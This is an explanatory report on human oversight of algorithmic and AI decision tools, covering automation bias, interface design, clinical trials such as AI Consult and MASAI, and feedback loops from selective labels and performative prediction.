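Performance targets can also keep reviewers from intervening, even when no rule forbids it. The EDPS says that many Robodebt staff processed notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions among people who had the power to override. But the whistleblower said that officers could not check results against a recipient's own evidence, which suggests that some of them lacked the power too.

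A high rate of agreement often makes people suspect that reviewers have stopped thinking. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system, but its recommendations may also have usually been good.

If software makes 1,000 yes-or-no assessments and gets 50 wrong, careful officers might override exactly those 50, while careless officers might override 50 at random. The random overrides would, on average, correct 2.5 wrong assessments and change 47.5 right ones to wrong. Both groups would agree with the software 95 per cent of the time, but the careful officers would finish with no errors and the careless ones with about 95. To tell the groups apart, an assessor needs to know how often officers override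 the software when it is wrong and how often when it is right.

An assessor can learn more from an agreement rate when they know the system's precision. If the hypothetical agency's reviewers accepted 95 per cent of the month's 600 flags, they would approve 570 debts. Only 240 of the flagged claims involve real overpayments, so at least 330 of those debts would be wrong.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice when they were free to do so. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to return. They then trained software to predict who would do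 well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent, while a "fair" version left both out.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no software, some had the fair version and some had the generic version. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

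The professionals followed the generic version as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic version from discriminating. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italians, whatever the software advised. Everyone was free to reject the advice, so a lack of authority cannot explain the result.

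It is less clear how strongly the advice influenced people. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), a summary from the JRC team, said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Gaudeul and colleagues report that discriminatory advice shifted people's choices towards what it recommended, but that people also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. The two accounts are compatible if the discriminatory advice had only a weak effect. The generic software was also the more accurate of the two by the researchers' own measure, at 91.7 per cent against 84.5 per cent in the lending task, although they did not use a separate test set. Participants paid by results may therefore have had a financial reason to accept its bias.

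In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override. Their responses can suggest why people behave this way, but the sample is too small to show how common the behaviour is. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) give a longer account of the study in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the JRC. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear rules for overriding and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Both recommendations seem sensible, but the experiment did not test either.

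### Does requiring a reviewer make a bad system easier to adopt?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 relied on staff using their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. The documents seldom cited evidence that people can provide the oversight expected of them, and most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they cannot do so reliably. London police, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often departed from algorithmic advice, frequently to detain people whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

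Green's larger concern is that requiring human review can help a faulty tool into use. When an agency wants to use a tool that the public would not trust on its own, it adds a reviewer, whose presence reassures people enough for the tool to go ahead. If the reviewer can't catch the tool's errors, the tool is still used, and the reviewer can be blamed for them. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the vendors chose the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

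He is equally sceptical of guidance that treats frequent overrides as proof of real oversight. He says an agency should improve or stop using a system that it does not trust without many overrides.

Green wants agencies to prove their case before adopting an algorithm, and he does not conclude that they should let the software run alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show by experiment that people can oversee the particular tool and make better decisions with it. Developers could test the tool first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and monitoring would continue after adoption. Some uses would be rejected whatever the experiments found, because Green thinks no reviewer can make an unjust use of an algorithm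 acceptable.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is more mixed. Operators have caught errors in automated systems in several studies, and research keeps finding designs that help them. Sterz and colleagues therefore consider it premature to dismiss oversight before settling what effective oversight is. Green partly concedes this. He cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls it an open empirical question how well human oversight can work at best.

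His evidence also covers less than his title suggests, because he defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Most of the studies he cites therefore provide little evidence about a team that looks for patterns across thousands of decisions and has the system changed. Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight, and his own proposal relies on something similar.

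Others defend human involvement for reasons besides catching errors. *Better together* (2025) calls it a normative and political choice, which a society might keep even if software could do all the overseeing. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, argues that lenders need human judgement because real circumstances are often too complex for a purely algorithmic model. These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't entitle an agency to claim that the person will catch the software's mistakes.

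None of these replies meets Green's demand for prior evidence. The EDPS largely shares that demand, saying that evidence must drive the design of oversight. It describes, among others, a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their overseers, rotate the people in oversight roles and remain open to challenge in court. Laboratory volunteers may behave differently from employees with a backlog and a target, so an agency should test its own reviewers at their real workload.

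The hypothetical agency could decide before the test that its reviewers must reject at least 340 of the 360 false alarms in a normal month's flags. If they rejected only 200, the agency would be on course to bill 160 people a month for money they did not owe, and having a person make the final decision would not justify launching the system.

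## Fit the recommendation into the working routine

The way the software presents flags partly determines how many false alarms reviewers reject. Suppose the hypothetical agency's reviewers confirm 90 per cent of correct flags and 30 per cent of wrong ones. With 240 correct flags and 360 wrong ones in a month, they issue 216 correct debt notices and 108 wrong ones, so a third of the people who receive a notice owe nothing. If a new screen makes the reviewers quicker to agree and they confirm 50 per cent of wrong flags, the wrong notices rise to 180, or 45 per cent of the total.

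Making reviewers more suspicious of flags can also lead them to dismiss right ones. If they confirmed only 10 per cent of wrong flags and only 60 per cent of right ones, wrong debts would fall to 36, but the agency would dismiss 96 real overpayments instead of 24. A better design helps reviewers reject more wrong flags without dismissing more right ones.

Automation bias raises the number of wrong flags that reviewers confirm. Alert fatigue sets in when people have seen so many unimportant warnings that they start to clear new ones unread. The harm it does depends on which response takes the least effort. Tired reviewers will miss real overpayments if closing a pop-up dismisses the flag, but will bill people who owe nothing if closing it approves the debt.

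### How experts respond to wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying mammogram findings. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8 per cent for the least experienced and 45.5 per cent for the most experienced.

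The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The suggestions were also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, probably more often than a hospital would accept from a real product. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead an expert, but weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. A randomised trial from the same year, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, gave some of its 50 doctors access to a language model. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors with only the usual resources.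 The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it apparently made little use of what it could do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or the model is part of a shared diagnostic routine.

Training does not remove the problem, however. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the doctors received error-free recommendations.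 For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the three unaltered cases contributed nothing to that gap, scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower on average. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the researchers designed the marking scheme to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, which might have enlarged the difference. But a simpler measure, the share of cases in which doctors gave the right leading diagnosis, was also lower with flawed advice, at 76.1 per cent compared with 90.5 per cent with error-free advice.

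The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. Doctors given flawed recommendations lost the help that good recommendations would have provided, and may also have followed the errors. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap between the two groups came from the lost help and how much from the errors.

Doctors in ordinary practice may also treat a model's text more cautiously. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, compared clinical notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes from doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong assessment.

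### Choices at the moment of decision

A designer can change what reviewers see, when they see it and how much work each response takes.

| Design choice | Benefit | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer judges before seeing the output | The output cannot shape the first reading of the case | Time for an unaided judgement | The reviewer enters a token answer to reveal the output |
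| The screen shows the source facts | The reviewer can check the output on the spot | More to read | The reviewer skims the facts and looks at the coloured flag |
| The screen shows uncertainty | The reviewer can spend more time on doubtful cases | Regular checks of the scores against outcomes | The reviewer treats a high score as proof |
| An alert interrupts the work | The reviewer sees an urgent warning in time | An interruption for every false alarm | The reviewer closes alerts unread |
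| The reviewer gives a reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing | Agreement stops being the easier choice | Writing time in every case | The reviewer pastes the same sentence each time |

The EDPS says that recording an initial judgement before seeing the system's can reduce automation bias, and suggests doing this for work that is not urgent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a stricter version used in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish mammography study. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the software's result. The software acted as an independent third reader, and a scan it scored highly enough went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement performed better than ordinary double reading.

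The hypothetical agency would find this harder to copy because its reviewers see only flagged claims, so they know what the model concluded even if the screen hides it. The agency could mix 200 unflagged claims into the monthly queue of 600. At 15 minutes each, these would take 50 of the 90 hours that its two reviewers have left after the short checks, leaving time for 80 full reviews instead of 180. Reviewers could no longer be certain that a claim was flagged, but they could still guess, since three in four would be.

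Reviewers need the evidence for and against the output, in an order that helps them use it. The EDPS guidance *Human Oversight* recommends clear, simple displays, but warns against oversimplifying them and says that even a colour can prompt hasty acceptance. In the hypothetical case software, a red banner reading "Overpaid by $1,000" would present a conclusion. A neutral line reading "Employer reports $1,000 for this fortnight; claimant declared nothing" would give the reviewer something to investigate, and could sit beside the payslip and the claimant's reply.

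The amount to check also matters. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, psychologists and computer scientists oversaw software that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the software handled badly. These preferences came from four small groups and do not show that selective checking catches more errors. For the hypothetical agency, where each wrong approval can cost somebody money, selective attention makes more sense within a file, so the software could put the fortnights with conflicting figures at the top.

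A cue about reliability can help people decide which advice to question. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based the rating on the average from three language models of different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

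The doctors received the cues together, so the result cannot show which one helped. Planted errors may also be easier for the three other models to detect than natural ones, since all the models might make the same natural mistake. An organisation that wants to use such a rating should test it on its own system's real errors.

The hypothetical agency could require reviewers to name the document that proves or disproves each debt, whichever way they decide, so that approval isn't the easier choice. At one minute per flag, this would take 10 hours a month. A named document is harder to fake than a free-text comment, and a manager can check it later. The argument for requiring a document for both decisions rests on reasoning, though, and a trial would be needed to show that it reduces wrong approvals.

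### Do explanations improve oversight?

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the software is wrong. The EDPS recommends explainable systems but also cites evidence that explanations can make people worse at noticing errors.

The EDPS cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. People valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and a correct answer brought a reward. But when 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written cases in a 2021 experiment, they chose the right treatment significantly less often if a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Bansal and colleagues (2021) also found that explanations can increase overreliance.

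Simple explanations appear on both sides, so simplicity alone doesn't determine whether an explanation helps. It probably matters more whether the reader can use the explanation to check the answer. If the hypothetical software explains a flag with the words "reported pay exceeds declared pay by $1,000 in the fortnight to 14 June", a reviewer can compare that with one payslip. If it says "irregular work raises the risk of overpayment", the reviewer has nothing to verify, and the explanation would sound just as plausible beside a wrong flag.

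An accurate explanation of an automated decision can still leave out the fault. Methods such as SHAP and LIME estimate how an input contributed to a particular output. If a system flagged a case because of an averaged fortnightly income figure, such a method could correctly identify that figure as the reason without showing that no employer had reported it. The EDPS says more generally that explanations of a model's routine behaviour may not expose its limits in unusual cases, where oversight matters most.

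Some researchers therefore prefer models that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. For the hypothetical agency, a rule that compares two pay figures for the same fortnight may need no separate explanation. Whatever model it chooses, the agency would still need to give claimants an account clear enough for them to challenge a debt, even if that account does not make the reviewer more accurate.

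### Timing the alerts: AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship. Its first language-model tool, launched in February 2024, gave advice when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits and often did not act on correct advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, AI Consult.

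AI Consult automatically sends the notes so far to GPT-4o each time a clinician finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves to another. The clinician therefore records a judgement before seeing any comment on it. A green tick means that the model found no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision.

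Small details affected whether clinicians could use the advice. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and retracting it was awkward. Early versions showed nothing when the model flagged no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green tick in response. When a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the system also checked whatever they were still typing, which could set off a series of inappropriate pop-ups until engineers changed the trigger.

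Penda controlled alert fatigue mostly through the instructions and examples it gave the model. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history had triggered too many red alerts, so Penda made the threshold for those gaps more lenient. Some of those alerts were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their note-taking drastically to satisfy them all. In live use, the tool also responded more slowly as more clinicians used it at once, and Penda had to rework the code to bring the average response time below three seconds.

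From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, in a study covering nearly 40,000 visits. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have received, so researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing the alerts had changed little.

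In March, Penda began a more active rollout. Skilled users of the tool coached their colleagues, managers tracked how clinicians responded to alerts, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40 per cent among those without it. The share of visits whose first check was red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians seem to have learned to avoid some problems before the software flagged them. The 10 per cent of clinicians with the most unresolved alerts did not improve, and they got worse towards the end.

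Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction from March, with active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The February reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the later gains to the active rollout, but Penda had also spent February speeding up the software and revising its instructions to the model. Comparing the two periods cannot separate the effect of the coaching from the effect of these changes.

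Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. A clinic would have to find about a quarter more time per visit before it could expect the same benefit.

Clinicians probably should not read a green tick as approval. The raters found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68 per cent where it was red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about the same whatever the colour. These percentages are rough, because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

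The number of unresolved red alerts also has a weakness as a target, because a clinician can lower it either by correcting a mistake or by giving in to a wrong alert. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in its analysis, so the later trial by a largely independent team is a useful check.

### Did patients benefit from AI Consult?

Korom and colleagues found fewer errors in the notes but no clear difference in patients' health. Eight days after a visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

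*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose clinicians had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (below 1 favours the tool), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The researchers estimated that the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

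AI Consult did improve the records. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also rated 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts, judging 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the experts considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, these clinicians seem to have erred more often by disregarding it than by trusting it too much.

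That is the opposite of what the Qazi trials were designed to test, and a design that only discourages agreement would make it worse. Unlike the rollout in March, the trial of Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to use the tool, and their absence may have weakened the tool's effect on patients.

There are other reasons better decisions might not visibly change patients' health. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that many common conditions clear up with little treatment. Hospital admissions and deaths are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect. The Nairobi trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to rule out rare harm.

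### Deciding how many people look: the MASAI trial

Software can also change the routine by determining how many people examine a case. In standard mammography screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a routine in which software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

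The savings come from the many scans that need only one reader. Reading 100 scans twice takes 200 readings. If 10 of those scans scored 10, the new routine would take 110 readings, a cut of 45 per cent. The trial cut the reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, against 5.0 with standard reading, or about one more cancer for every 700 women. False positives did not rise significantly.

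Finding more cancers does not by itself show that women live longer, because some cancers would never have caused illness. The panel thinks such overdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the additional cancers, since most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, are a more informative measure, and the AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that the new routine was no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Sensitivity, which counts interval cancers as misses, was significantly higher, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5 per cent. These results support the routine as a way to find cancer with less work, but they do not measure deaths.

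The trial's results also apply to the routine as a whole. The software both assigned the readers and advised them, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the improvement came from each function.

The main danger is that a cancer gets a low score and therefore no second reader. In a retrospective comparison, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. Both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which patients get a second reader even if the written rule stays the same, so a screening programme should check the scores again before installing an update.

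In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, however low its score, whereas the hypothetical agency's reviewers see only flagged claims. Using the model's score to assign one or two reviewers to each flagged claim might save time or catch more false alarms, but it would not uncover overpayments in the claims the model didn't flag.

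## Return outcomes to the reviewers, the managers and the model

A screening programme learns of some cancers it missed from interval cancers. A benefit agency has no equivalent for missed overpayments, since few claimants report being overpaid. It does hear about wrong debts, but often months later, and the reviewer who approved the debt may never find out. The agency can learn from its decisions only if it records them in enough detail to match them with outcomes that arrive much later, often in another department.

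### What to record

A record should let somebody reconstruct the decision as it looked at the time. For one flagged claim, the hypothetical agency's record might read:

| Field | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Employer reported $1,000 for the fortnight to 14 June; claimant declared nothing |
| Model version | Version 3, flagging threshold 0.6 |
| Output | Flagged, score 0.71 |
| What the reviewer saw | The flag and both pay figures; no payslip |
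| Action and reason | Approved a $400 debt after nine minutes, on the employer's report |
| Later outcome | No overpayment: a payslip showed that the pay was for work done before the claim began |
| Appeal | Lodged 3 August, upheld 10 September; agency cancelled the debt and refunded $120 |

The agency should copy the input values into the record as the model received them. If the record only links to the live file, nobody can reproduce the flag once an official corrects the pay figure. The entry for what the reviewer saw also protects the reviewer. Without it, a manager who finds a payslip in the file might conclude that the reviewer ignored it, even if the payslip arrived weeks after the decision.

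The outcome field needs a value for "unknown". If the software stores a blank as "no overpayment", the training data will label all 9,400 unflagged claims as correct. Only 60 of those labels will be wrong, but they cover a fifth of the month's real overpayments, and a model trained on the mislabeled claims would learn to keep missing similar ones.

These records contain personal data about claimants and a detailed log of how each member of staff works. The agency therefore has to limit who can read them and set a deletion date that falls after the last possible appeal.

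### Who needs which feedback

| Recipient | What they receive | How soon | What they must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The outcome of each case they decided, with the evidence that settled it | Within days of the outcome | The decision in that case, and how they judge similar ones |
| Team manager | Errors and review times by type of claim | Weekly | Workload, targets and guidance |
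| Model owner | Outcomes for each model version and group of claimants | Monthly, or at once for a repeated fault | The threshold, the data, and whether the model runs at all |
| Head of policy | Appeal rulings that call a rule into question | On the day of the ruling | The rule, and earlier decisions that relied on it |
| Claimant | The decision, the evidence and any correction | With the decision | The evidence on file, and the decision itself through an appeal |

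The last column matters most, since Robodebt's officials received tribunal rulings for years and kept the rule that the rulings undermined.

Appeals alone would show reviewers only one kind of mistake. At the confirmation rates assumed earlier, the hypothetical reviewers send 108 wrong notices and dismiss 24 real overpayments each month. Some people who receive wrong notices will appeal, but people whose overpayments were dismissed have no reason to. Reviewers who hear only about wrong notices may start to dismiss correct flags, so the agency should also reopen a random sample of dismissed flags and tell reviewers what it finds.

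Feedback that takes months may arrive after the reviewer has forgotten the case. In X-ray security screening, software called Threat Image Projection avoids this delay by occasionally adding a fictional threat to an image and immediately showing the screener whether they caught it. The EDPS says this keeps screeners attentive and helps them learn. An agency could do the same with old cases whose outcome it knows, as long as no test case can produce a real notice.

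The EDPS also warns organisations not to make the operator a scapegoat. When somebody misses an alert, it wants investigators to ask why the number of alerts had become unmanageable. Reviewers who expect punishment for every mistake they record have a reason to describe their mistakes vaguely.

### Why approvals and overrides are not outcome labels

A reviewer's decision is a conclusion drawn from the evidence on the screen, and it may not match the outcome label, which records what later turned out to be true. Engineers may still be tempted to train on decisions because they are plentiful and available the same day.

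The hypothetical reviewers approve 324 flags, of which 108 are wrong, and dismiss 276, of which 24 are real overpayments. Training on these decisions would give the model 132 false labels out of 600, or 22 per cent. Random errors might partly cancel out over many months, but reviewers' mistakes are usually systematic. If the screen makes irregular pay look suspicious, most of the wrongly approved flags will be for people with irregular pay. The retrained model then flags more of these people, reviewers approve the flags for the same reason, and they agree with the model more often.

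*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model feedback loop, in which a model's training data depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions. Automation bias strengthens the loop because some approvals merely repeat the model's recommendation.

Experts' decisions carry some information, especially where outcomes are missing. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases on which experts consistently agree to make up for some of the missing outcomes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome only if they decide to investigate the call. The method beat the alternatives in every case except the one the paper describes as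 the method's failure mode. However, agreement does not prove accuracy, because experts can share the same mistake.

Overrides are better used as leads than as outcome labels. If reviewers keep rejecting one type of flag, the model's owner knows which claims to examine, and a full investigation of them can supply real outcome labels.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Outcome records also have gaps where an earlier decision prevented anyone from learning the outcome, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A risk tool predicts whether a defendant would miss court or commit another crime if released, but nobody can observe this for a defendant who stays in jail. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child welfare staff see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose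 to investigate.

Medical researchers have long studied this problem under the name verification bias. It arises because doctors order the definitive test only for selected patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 2023 work by Corbin and colleagues in which testing a model only on patients with known outcomes substantially distorted the estimate of its performance in use.

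The hypothetical agency has the same gap. Every overpayment among the 600 claims it investigates is one the model found, so the model would appear to miss none if the agency judged it on those claims alone.

Statisticians often correct for gaps in data by giving extra weight to the kinds of case that are rarely recorded. This requires at least a few cases of each kind, and an agency that never investigates unflagged claims has none to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. Records frequently omit some of that information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a judge may notice something in court that never enters the data. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in the respect that led the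 judge to release one of them.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining a model only on accepted cases can make it as wrong as its settings allow. In their example, put here in terms of loans, all the applicants would repay, and they fall into two groups, one with 90 per cent of them and the other with 10 per cent. The model has a single weight, which raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone who scores zero or more.

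With complete information, the best permitted weight is zero and the lender accepts everybody. But a lender that starts with any positive weight sees repayments only from the small group, and retraining on these drives the weight to its maximum, even if nobody's behaviour changes. The large group never gets a loan, so the lender never obtains the data that would correct the model.

One method keeps rejected applicants in the training data. For each one, it takes a range of plausible repayment probabilities and trains the model to minimize a cautious estimate of the worst loss within that range. In simulated lending, the results closely matched those of a lender who could see every outcome. The method still needs a defensible range, which can't be derived from the accepted cases alone.

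### Predictions that make themselves come true

A prediction can also change the outcome later used to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, preprint 2023; published in *Patterns*, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these are the patients who benefited from it, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

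A standard check can miss the harm. For example, suppose each group has 100 patients and the hospital used to treat all of them.

| Hypothetical results | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 70, treated | 70, treated |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 50, treated | 30, untreated |
| AUROC of the survival model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

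Twenty more people die within six months, and the model's measured discrimination improves, because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse.

Conversely, if doctors give extra treatment to patients the model rates as high-risk and it works, those patients survive, the model appears to have been wrong about them, and its AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest considering this possibility when interpreting results such as the low AUROC of the first Epic sepsis model, although poor performance in a new hospital is another possible explanation.

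A model's accuracy after release, including good calibration, cannot establish that the model is beneficial. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the cases it gives a 30 per cent risk turn out to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference. Their proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients, a single cut-off and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. They do not show how often harmful models go unnoticed.

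These predictions can also hide later progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival. If the technology improves, those patients might survive with ECMO, but nobody would find out because none of them would receive it. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction can obstruct learning even when it does not change the outcome. If a patient would have died with or without treatment, withdrawing the treatment still prevents doctors from learning this.

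The hypothetical agency could make the same mistake if it records "overpayment confirmed" whenever a claimant pays without protest or does not reply. If a wrong flag leads to a wrong debt and the claimant gives up, the agency will count the flag as correct. It should record the outcome as "unknown" until evidence of the claimant's pay settles it.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put this kind of influence into mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it aims to predict. Their notation is:

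- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *z* is one case, made up of its features *x* and its outcome *y*.
- *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model with parameters *θ*.
- *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on case *z*.

At round *t*, the organisation uses the model *θ*ₜ and collects the data that result. Retraining then chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data:

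*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* that minimises the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over cases *z* from *D*(*θ*ₜ).

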